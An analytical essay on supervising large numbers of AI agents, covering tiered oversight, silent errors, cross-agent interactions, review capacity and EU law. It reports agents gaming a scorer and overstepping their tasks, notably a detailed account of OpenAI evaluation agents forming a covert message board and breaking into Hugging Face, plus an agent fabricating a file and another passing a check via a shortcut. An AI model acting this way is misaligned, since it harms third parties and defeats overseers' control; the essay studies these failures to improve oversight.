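The tiered system came first on all five benchmarks, but some margins are too small to mean much. It led on SafetyBench by 0.7 points, with a reported error of plus or minus 2.12 and no reported tests of statistical significance. With the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, its lead on red teaming rose to 8.2 points, but a single model that reasoned step by step did slightly better on MedSafetyBench. Using Flash, the tiered system cost about six times as much per case as asking the model once and took about 19 seconds instead of under four.

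### Which tier matters most

The researchers also removed agents tier by tier to see how much each tier contributed. Performance fell most when they removed all three first-tier agents and least when they removed the single third-tier agent. But removing three agents would probably do more damage than removing one whatever their tier, so the comparison doesn't isolate each tier's contribution. The test used MedSafetyBench. The paper describes the benchmark's score as a measure of harm, with lower scores being safer, but treats higher scores as better in its results.

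Other experiments also suggested that the lower tiers matter. The full system scored over 3.2 percent better than versions that put every agent on the same tier, and the version with only third-tier roles did worst. Putting the strongest model on the first tier worked nearly as well as using it on every tier, and was safer than saving it for the top tier.

In Garicano's pyramid, the least knowledgeable workers sit at the bottom. They can know little because they pass on whatever they can't solve. But a first-tier agent that wrongly classifies a case as harmless may not pass it on. The people or systems that decide what goes up may therefore need to be among the best the company has, which would reverse Garicano's arrangement.

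On the triage scenarios, the tiered system's accuracy also rose with the number of agents, from about 57 percent with one to 68.6 percent with six, then declined slightly. A simple majority vote levelled off at around 62.8 percent after three or four agents. The comparison is biased toward the tiered system because the researchers tried several ways of dividing each number of agents among the tiers and reported the best.

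Finally, six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios, first making their own decisions and then reviewing the agents' reasoning and recommendation. (The paper gives the number of doctors as five in one place.) The system alone got eight scenarios right. With the doctors' feedback it got 12 right, or 60 percent, compared with an average of 51.8 percent for the doctors on their own. The feedback corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answer wrong.

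This is encouraging, but 20 scenarios is a small sample. The doctors reviewed every scenario, including those the system had got right, so the improvement is weak evidence that the system can pick out the cases where it needs help. The doctors agreed moderately well about whether human oversight had been necessary, with a reliability score of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The score was only 0.26 for whether the system's advice was appropriate, and slightly below zero, meaning no agreement, for whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. It may be easier to tell that a case needs an expert than to tell whether the answer is good.

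### Mistakes that nobody passes up

The argument so far depends on the lower level knowing when it can't solve a problem. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a worker who can't solve a problem produces nothing, so she knows she has failed and can ask for help. But the agent that reuses an encryption number still produces a program that runs, so it may not know that it needs help.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. It does 900 correctly, passes 80 up, and gets 20 wrong without noticing. Its supervisor receives 80 questions and sees 920 finished tasks, with nothing to mark the 20 that are wrong. Even if she answers every question correctly, those 20 tasks are still wrong. Replacing her with a better expert or adding another level above her doesn't help, because the agent never passes them up.

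These silent errors also make the hierarchy look more efficient than it is. If the agent recognised all 100 tasks that were beyond it, and each question took the supervisor a tenth of a unit of time, she could handle 100 agents. The agent asks about only 80, so by the formula she could handle 125. If it never asked, she could in theory supervise any number of agents. A company that assigns more agents to each supervisor because they rarely ask for help may give the least supervision to the agents that are worst at noticing their own mistakes.

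The most direct remedy is for the supervisor to check a random sample of the finished tasks, which doesn't require the agent to notice anything. If she checks 5 percent of the 920, she reads 46 tasks and would find one of the 20 faults on average, but more than a third of the time she would find none. Checking 10 percent would catch two faults on average, but she would have to read 92 tasks, more than the number of questions she already answers.

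Sampling is therefore likely to miss any particular fault, but it is a good way to estimate how common faults are. Over 20 batches of 1,000 tasks, a 5 percent sample would find about 20 faults among 920 checked tasks, enough to show that roughly 2 percent of the finished work is wrong. A cryptographer, rather than the lead, would have to check any encryption routines in the sample.

Another remedy is to send high-stakes cases up however confident the agent is. The payments company could require a second expert to review every change to encryption or to the movement of customers' money. If this rule covered a tenth of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have kept, the supervisor would have 92 extra cases, the same as with a 10 percent random sample, and her span would fall from 125 to 58. She would be more likely to catch the most damaging faults than with random sampling, and she would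 catch more faults overall if they are more common in the work that the rule covers.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* suggests that AI agents can escalate cases according to their stakes. The final agent's average confidence score was higher when the system asked for human review than when it didn't, and scores above about 0.90 mostly occurred in high-risk or critical-risk cases. The researchers call this counterintuitive and take it as a sign of sophisticated judgment. A simpler explanation may be that the score measures the agent's confidence in its own risk assessment. An agent that is sure a case is dangerous would then report high confidence and also ask for a doctor's review.

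Either way, the finding doesn't show that the agents know the limits of their knowledge. An agent that rates the risk itself can also underrate it out of ignorance. If it doesn't know why the number must change, it has no reason to consider the routine dangerous. A fixed rule that covers every encryption change avoids this problem, but somebody has to foresee which kinds of work need one.

Triggers outside the agent can catch some of what such rules miss. These might include a failed test, unusual network traffic, a customer's complaint or an objection from another agent. Lin and colleagues activate their supervising agent with a filter that doesn't rely on the agent to report that it needs help. Similarly, a rule can let any one of three first-tier medical agents send a case up. Such triggers bring more false alarms, and the three agents help less if they all miss the same problems. Some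 triggers also come too late, such as a customer's complaint that somebody has already read her messages.

### How well agents know when to ask

The healthcare researchers came closest to testing silent errors when they told some agents to prefer low risk ratings, justify doing too little, and resist escalating a case unless absolutely necessary. The system became less safe as the share of these agents grew, though it stayed safer than two other multi-agent systems under the same pressure. This is good evidence that several tiers can compensate for some bad judgment at the bottom. But an agent told to play down risks may leave clues in its reasoning that an agent making an honest mistake would not.

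Agents that deal directly with patients seem to have trouble recognising when they need more information. According to *Beyond Agreeable Chatbots*, medical chatbots often give an agreeable answer to an incomplete or ambiguous question when they should identify what is missing or challenge an unsafe assumption. The answer can sound plausible and reassuring but still be unsafe. A chatbot that hasn't noticed that information is missing has no reason to escalate the case, so a better doctor at the next level wouldn't help.

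A company can measure this weakness in its own agents before deciding how many to assign to each supervisor. It could give an agent 100 tasks that it knows are beyond the agent, mixed in with other work, and count how many the agent passes to its supervisor. If the agent keeps 20 of them, it is no better at recognising its limits than the one in the example. The company might accept that error rate for the layout of the mobile app, where users will soon notice a mistake, and still require a second cryptographer to read every encryption change.

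## The case for overseeing interactions between agents

A cryptographer could judge every encryption change correctly, and the company could still lose its data. Suppose the encryption team decides to destroy each day's key after 30 days, which limits the damage if somebody steals one. The database team decides to keep encrypted backups for 90 days, because some faults take weeks to discover. Each decision is good practice in its own field, and a specialist would approve either, but together they make every backup more than 30 days old unreadable.

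A supervisor who examines agents one at a time will find nothing wrong when no single agent has made a mistake. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue that models that each follow their rules can still fail as a group, because one model's output becomes the next one's input and small deviations can grow as they pass along. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave experiments for later work. Reid and colleagues conclude that a company has to govern the whole system, since some failures can't be reduced to the failures of individual agents.

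On this view, danger often comes from exchanges between agents. A hierarchy gives every agent a supervisor, but it leaves the top supervisor to oversee most of those exchanges.

### Pairs that only the lead oversees

The payments company's 100 agents form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Each team of ten contains 45 pairs, so the ten teams contain 450 in total. The other 4,500 pairs, or 91 percent, join agents from different teams. An AI supervisor has authority over at most one agent in such a pair, and only the lead has authority over both.

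She is also poorly qualified to judge what the agents send each other. Her field is databases, so she understands one side of the 900 pairs that link a database agent to an agent on another team, and neither side of the remaining 3,600.

Another layer of management would change this only slightly. If the company put five supervisors between the lead and the teams, each responsible for two teams, each supervisor would take over the 100 pairs with one agent in each of its teams. Together they would cover 500 pairs, leaving 4,000 cross-team pairs with no common supervisor below the lead. The total number of pairs also grows faster than the workforce. Doubling the workforce to 200 agents would produce 19,900 pairs, about four times as many.

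A count of pairs doesn't measure danger. Most pairs of agents will never exchange anything, and one exchange about customers' money can matter more than a thousand about the color of a button. The count also leaves out problems that arise only when three agents interact, and 100 agents form 161,700 groups of three. But however carefully the company designs its hierarchy, most possible exchanges will have no supervisor close to them.

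### Where exchanges go unchecked

Handoffs between teams are the clearest case. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate request that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Supervisors who each watched only one of the agents could miss the error, because the chatbot's message was accurate and the booking was valid.

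Agents can also mislead one another through shared files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. It asked another agent to look the list up, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that the list didn't exist.

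Delegation creates a different gap. Suppose an agent on the mobile team isn't allowed to issue refunds, so it asks an agent on the fraud team that is allowed to. The fraud agent issues the refund, because developers generally don't train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the right to give it. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem. The log shows an authorised agent making a permitted refund, even though nobody with authority approved it.

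Some agents start helper agents while they work, and these don't appear on any organisation chart. A tax agent might start six helpers to apply new rules in six countries. If its supervisor notices that it is using last year's rules and shuts it down, the helpers will go on applying those outdated rules with nobody in charge unless the shutdown also reaches them.

Finally, acts that are harmless individually can do damage together. Bisconti and colleagues point out that agents that all respect their access limits can together reveal protected information, because a reader can combine their outputs. One of the payments company's agents might publish a table of fraud investigations by postcode and date. Another might apologise to a customer, publicly and by name, because a review delayed her payment that day. In a small postcode, her neighbours could work out that the company had investigated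 her for fraud.

Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. That is a large share, but most failures had other causes. The coordination category also included agents that wandered off their task or acted against their own stated reasoning, which a supervisor watching a single agent might well have noticed. In another study they cite, of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan at the first step predicted failure better than anything else, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received. That system would probably have gained most from a better check on one agent, the planner.

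### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking somebody without authorisation. Two researchers from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the fullest account of how the group formed.

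OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. But they all installed software from the same internal service, which, as Wijk and colleagues note, wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

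Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in the shared service. On the evening of July 8, one of them left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

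These agents had different tasks, but they all aimed to convince the automated scorer that they had solved an impossible task in the proper way. They believed the scorer would read their records to see how they had obtained the answer. It didn't, so this work didn't improve their scores.

The group soon developed its own hierarchy. An agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, then sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from this agent, either directly or through others. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

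The agents also made rules for working together, such as asking others to hold off or announcing a risky step so that others could object. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to its plan, got no reply, and went ahead.

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage took part, and the total reached about 700. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended them. Hugging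 Face locked out the rest on July 13.

In at least one case, an exchange between agents seems to have caused the harm. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising on its own that its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the board, decided that the activity was wrong, and left. Wijk and colleagues also judge that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

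Still, the interactions between the agents weren't the only problem. Many of the agents were trying to cheat before they encountered any others, and many knew that the attack was outside their task. A supervisor watching any one of them closely would have seen plenty to object to.

### Which oversight was running

OpenAI had closed off the agents' environments and restricted their internet access, and it monitored its own infrastructure for signs of a security breach. That monitoring raised an alarm on June 27, during an earlier run of the same evaluation. According to OpenAI, the responders traced the activity to agents using the software service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

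On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and brought it down. Security staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents had a new board within two days. The next alert came on July 19, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

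Oversight of the agents' own behavior was mostly switched off. OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI says they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI also left out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked without the instructions that OpenAI gives its released products, and without "auto-review", in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen.

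These gaps seem to have mattered a lot. OpenAI says the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In tests after the incident, the standard product instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same evaluation. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and it improved its monitoring after learning what to look for, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

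If the estimates are roughly right, they weaken the case for a new kind of oversight for interactions. Reasoning monitors and auto-review, which examine what individual agents think and do, would have caught this failure of interaction because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But a monitor of this kind would have nothing to flag in the backup example.

More visibility alone wouldn't have been enough either, because the exchanges went unchecked even though people had seen them. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and the responders saw another in June. OpenAI says that nobody yet understood what the board meant for containing the agents, and that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know how significant it was.

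### Recording exchanges and limiting them

Proposals for overseeing interactions usually begin with better records. Reid and colleagues want companies to log the whole chain of actions and handoffs, and to give each running copy of an agent its own identity so that copies of the same model can be told apart in the log. They would also record how the receiving agent interpreted a message. In the Sydney example, the log would then show that the booking agent had assumed a departure from head office. In the AI Village, where the empty file looked as trustworthy as a real one, it would have helped to label shared files with who created them and on what evidence.

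Records mostly help after harm has occurred. To prevent harm, Reid and colleagues would narrow authority each time an agent delegates, so that the helper gets only the permissions its task requires. The system would check that authority again at every sensitive action, because a message from another agent isn't proof of permission. The fraud agent would have to confirm that someone entitled to approve the refund had done so. When a supervisor shuts down an agent, all its helpers should shut down too. In case they don't, each helper should have a time limit, and the company should cap how many helpers run at once and how many requests they make.

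A company can also reduce the number of channels. If each team at the payments company communicated with the others through one designated agent, there would be 450 channels inside the teams and 45 between them, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number. The company could then assign a competent checker to the more important of the 45. The drawback is that agents would correct errors more slowly. Bisconti and colleagues note that sparse networks keep errors from spreading but also make it harder for agents to correct one another. An encryption agent that spotted a mistake in the tax code would have to report it through two intermediaries, either of which might leave out an important detail.

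Such limits work only if they cover everything the agents share. Most of OpenAI's agents weren't supposed to communicate at all, a stricter rule than any the payments company could adopt, but agents still communicated through a service for installing software. OpenAI now says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its riskiest workloads can reach.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, which describes research the foundation would like to fund, adds limits on how fast agents can act and "circuit breakers" that halt activity when a network becomes unstable. A limit meant for one busy agent might have let through the messages from the first 53 agents on the OpenAI board, which averaged about 22 each in three hours. An alarm on the total number of messages would have had a better chance of catching them. OpenAI had an unplanned circuit breaker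 on July 4, when the agents' own traffic broke the service and people came to look. A deliberate circuit breaker could trip much earlier.

People also have to respond in time. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a monitor had flagged the first request for help on July 8, the hour would have ended while the board was still small. But an agent that allows 40 seconds for objections acts much faster than that. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown.

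Testing the assembled system can find some faults before any of this becomes necessary. Reid and colleagues recommend running all the agents together in a controlled environment and introducing faults at the handoffs, such as a missing helper or a corrupted message, to see whether the system recovers. At the payments company, trying to restore a 60-day-old backup would expose the missing keys, and the tester wouldn't need to know any cryptography.

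### Tracing a failure to an agent

When something goes wrong anyway, the company will want to know which agent caused it, but Reid and colleagues give three reasons it may not find out. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete but so long that nobody can pick out the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logging fills gaps in the record, but it can't identify a culprit in the backup example, where neither team is at fault.

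The Hugging Face investigation shows that authorship and cause can be very different. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the action that produced it. They concluded that the agents whose records they held had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. They could therefore say with some confidence which agent had written which message, but doing so took about 1,300 transcripts, OpenAI's cooperation and extensive help from AI analysts.

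Several agents contributed to the attack. The agent that started the board also prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials. Another agent found them, and later found the first way into Hugging Face's systems. A third took the group deeper into them and coordinated much of what followed. The agent that handed out hundreds of assignments was not a main coordinator of the attack, although it sent some related work.

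Stopping any one of these agents probably would not have prevented the incident. Other agents had set up a smaller message board about five hours before the main one, and agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May. When several agents come up with the same idea separately, the more useful explanation is what they had in common, which here was a shared service and a supply of impossible tasks.

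People still want to automate the search for the source of a failure, because nobody can spend six days on each one. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund tools that trace failures to particular agents, exchanges or chains of delegation, and it cites a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on doing this automatically, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Such a tool needs separate accuracy scores for identifying the agent and the step, because it might often name the right agent and still miss the step where the work went wrong. A company usually needs to know the step before it can repair anything.

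Scores from small systems could also mislead the payments company, which has 100 agents. A random guess is right 25 percent of the time when there are four agents to choose from, but only 1 percent of the time when there are 100. A tool that scored 50 percent with four agents would be twice as good as guessing, but it might not keep that score with 100 agents and a far longer log.

### Watching everything and understanding little of it

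The obvious objection is that a supervisor who watches all the agents will know the least about what any one of them is doing. A supervisor who sees every exchange at the payments company faces the lead's problem 4,950 times. OpenAI's experience in June supports this objection. The responders saw the message board and knew what the agents were using it for, but still concluded that the run could continue.

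One answer is that a supervisor can tell some exchanges are wrong without understanding their content. OpenAI's agents weren't supposed to communicate, so a single message showed that something had failed. Other warning signs also take little expertise to spot, such as a new channel that nobody set up, agents with unrelated tasks swapping files, or one agent suddenly giving orders to hundreds of others. But the payments company's agents are supposed to talk, so when two of them agreed in a working file to reuse an encryption number, the exchange looked like any other.

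The company can avoid part of this problem by having an expert set the format of the exchange. A cryptographer could require every encryption handoff to include how often the number changes, and a program could reject any answer except "with every message". She would have to set this rule only once, and the supervisor who watches the exchanges wouldn't need to know why it exists. But an agent could still fill in the field wrongly.

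When no rule covers an exchange, the supervisor could choose who should review it rather than judge it herself. In the backup example, she would only need to notice that one team's schedule for destroying keys and another's schedule for keeping backups concern the same data. She could then ask a specialist from each team to examine the two schedules together, because both specialists would approve if she asked them separately. Noticing such a connection takes some knowledge of both fields, but far less than writing an encryption routine does.

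An AI supervisor might know enough about all ten fields to do this better than the lead. But Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervisors built on the same kind of model as the agents can share their biases, and may even get caught in the same feedback loops. They recommend using several different sources of warning and giving supervisors separate authority.

Interaction oversight is therefore most dependable where a company can say in advance which agents have no reason to talk to each other. The payments company can rule out contact between the agents that try to break into its test systems and the agents that move customers' money, but not between its encryption and database agents, which have to agree on keys every day.

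## The case for limiting agents to what competent people can oversee

The payments company could also reconsider whether to run 100 agents. The system looks supervised because every agent has somebody above it on the organisation chart, but the company's lead can't judge nine of the ten reports she receives, so she can't tell a good encryption supervisor from a bad one. Adding more supervisors beneath her would give her more approvals she can't judge.

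The alternative is to limit the number of agents to what competent people can review. An agent that makes six changes a day, each taking ten minutes to read, needs an hour of somebody's attention every day. A person who can read carefully for five hours a day can therefore oversee five agents, and only in a field she knows. The lead could run five database agents, but she couldn't run any encryption agents until the company hired a cryptographer, however good the encryption team's AI supervisor seemed. With one expert in each of the ten fields, the company could run 50 of its 100 agents, since on this view nobody would really be overseeing the other 50.

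The same reasoning applies to how much freedom agents have. An agent that can only propose changes needs less watching than one that can release them to customers, so a company could run more of the first kind with the same staff.

### What supervising does to the supervisor

Those five hours depend on the reader staying alert. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that she won't stay alert, because overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. They connect current agents to decades of research on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to take over.

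One effect is *approval fatigue*. When an agent keeps asking for permission to continue, the user eventually stops paying close attention to what she approves. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. A developer who took the second shortcut would miss the reused encryption number.

The other effect is loss of skill. A cryptographer who stops writing encryption code may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to review it, and a new employee who has always used agents may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The lead is working much further outside her field when she oversees nine of her ten teams.

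The evidence for skill loss is still thin. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on developers' own accounts and on early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, a very different task from supervising agents. In the survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjusting coding agents' autonomy, 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their own code, which shows that the worry is common but not that the loss has happened.

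People may adapt to overseeing agents, as they did to using search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. A reviewer who has learned which requests matter would approve the rest quickly, but so would one who has stopped reading. The company would have to plant errors in the requests to tell the two apart.

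Tired reviewers could also make the agents worse. If a developer trains agents using approvals as a sign of success, the agents may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The researchers describe this as a possible feedback loop but haven't measured it.

Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, asking reviewers to record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, and regular work without AI. They don't propose a cap on the number of agents, but most of the remedies take time. If the lead spent one day in five on database work without AI, she could oversee four agents instead of five.

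### Responsibility without the means to act

A company can put someone in charge of an AI system without giving them what they need to oversee it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) list four requirements for effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it does, being able to direct it, and stepping in when it fails. (Passi also co-wrote the paper on approval fatigue, so the two works aren't independent.) In the agents Passi and Singh observed, developers had mostly provided ways to step in. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, but being able to pause an agent helps little if the supervisor can't tell when to do it.

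Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, and recognised it because everybody there knew how to do the analysis properly. One laboratory can't show how often this happens, but the case shows why a person who only checks answers may also need to know the method.

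Reading through an agent's work takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents had to work out which two cities where U.S. presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

The person in charge may then take the blame for failures she couldn't have prevented. Passi and Singh call such a person a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term, which comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If customers' data leaks because of the reused number, the lead may be blamed because her name is on the approval. Passi and Singh want companies to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

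They recommend layers of review by individual users, by teams and by the organisation as a whole. But each layer needs people who meet the four requirements, and the payments company will run out of such people long before it runs out of agents. Better agents may not solve this, because a supervisor who rarely sees a mistake can become complacent and miss the next one.

### How many agents one person can handle

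Human-robot interaction researchers were estimating how many robots one person can operate at once over 20 years ago. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) called this number *fan-out*. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) showed how to estimate it from experiments with a single robot.

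The estimate uses two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to bring it back to its best. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, its supervisor can attend to nine others while it runs, for a total of ten agents.

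This is an upper bound for identical agents that work independently. If the agents differ and she attends to them in turn, the one that needs attention most often determines how many she can oversee. If one agent can work alone for only 12 minutes, she has time for four others in between, so the limit falls to five.

The formula fails when agents affect one another, because how long the lead can safely leave one agent alone then depends on what the others are doing. Suppose she checks an encryption agent and finds its work correct. Ten minutes later, a database agent changes how the company stores its keys, and the encryption agent's work is now wrong even though that agent has done nothing new.

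Each check also takes longer, because she has to remember what the other agents have done. Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction effort to rise with the number of robots, partly because people can hold only a little information in working memory. If each additional agent adds half a minute to every check, the limit in the 27-minute example falls from ten to five. If changes by other agents also cut the time an agent can safely be left alone to 12 minutes, the limit falls to three. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes how supervisors have less time to intervene and more to keep track of when agents delegate to one another.

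Robot research doesn't give a figure for coding agents, but it is also a good reason not to treat ten as a target. Working arrangements range from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots. A later study found that the usual formulas overestimate how many robots people manage, because people act on their own guesses about how long a robot can cope alone. In simulations, teams whose operators had some spare capacity could outperform teams working at or near their limit.

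A more basic problem is that a lead with limited expertise can mistake apparent progress for real progress. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can move quickly towards its target and still be heading into a dead end. Similarly, an encryption agent's code can pass every test and still be insecure. A lead who can't spot the flaw would overestimate the agent's neglect time, just as unnoticed errors inflate a helper's span in Garicano's formula.

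### How much people review at AI laboratories

AI laboratories themselves supervise large numbers of coding agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses public documents to model how a typical leading developer does this. In the model, a person ordinarily reviews agent-written code before it is added to the company's codebase, and usually has to approve any command that isn't on a preset list. Automated monitors examine the agents' sessions, and people closely review a minority of those sessions.

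Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that an AI model monitors about 99.9 percent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and that its review arrives about 30 minutes later. It also reports that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week.

For comparison, the payments company's 100 agents would finish 3,000 changes in a five-day week. If each summary covered one change, thirty summaries would cover 1 percent of them, and a leading laboratory probably has far more agent activity than the payments company. Automated filters run before the human audit, so the summaries aren't a random sample, and thirty well-chosen ones could be more useful than thirty random ones. But people won't see a problem that the filters miss unless it turns up in code review.

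Code review is therefore the main point at which a person can stop a bad change, and Carlucci and colleagues describe how it could weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Agents submit more changes while the number of reviewers stays the same. Staff grant exceptions to permission rules and remove alarms that have never caught anything. Each step seems reasonable but reduces the margin for error. The monitor can't fully compensate, because its warning may arrive after a change has gone in. The researchers had no internal data from any laboratory, so this is a pattern to look for rather than one they observed.

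They also found that the public documents identify who can expand a model's use before an audit is complete, but not who can reduce it. Someone may have that authority internally. A limit on agents would depend on that person, and on knowing when the agents' work had exceeded their reviewers' capacity. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that laboratories regularly report the volume of agent-written changes relative to that capacity, which would provide this information.

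### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the company providing such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

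The Act requires much less of the company that uses the system. The company must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act doesn't clearly require the company to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. Article 14 also doesn't limit how many agents one person may oversee, so a competent person could still have to oversee 100.

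These duties don't apply yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Even then, many agents won't be covered, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but not ordinary coding agents. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the payments company's 100 coding agents, but it would cover an agent that decided which customers could borrow money.

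Lawyers disagree about how well the article fits agents. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it a poor fit because it assumes people can follow what a system is doing in real time and then halt or reverse it. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has foreseen what should trigger it. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after a payment to a criminal. Agents that work at superhuman speed and start other agents are even harder to follow.

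*AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system already covers agents, and concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues see this kind of mismatch between agents and the law as a reason for policymakers to change their approach. It could also be a reason for companies not to deploy those agents until they can comply, which is close to the case for limiting agents to what competent people can oversee.

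Singapore's government has published a framework that restricts agents' freedom more directly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the framework calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, covering high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any boundaries the user has set. People would have fewer decisions to make, but they would still need the knowledge to make them well.

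### When people can't keep up

Strictly limiting agents to what people can check would make them much less useful. One developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* used to produce a few hundred lines of code a week and now produces 10,000 to 20,000 with agents. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 25 to 50 hours to read each week's code. The paper concludes that reading all the code wasn't a realistic form of oversight in the project it studied. Passi and Singh also accept that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action.

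People might not keep to the limit either. *Hedwig* surveyed 21 developers, and their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. But 11 wanted agents to check in only at important milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. If a company requires more approvals than its staff want to give, they may rush their reviews.

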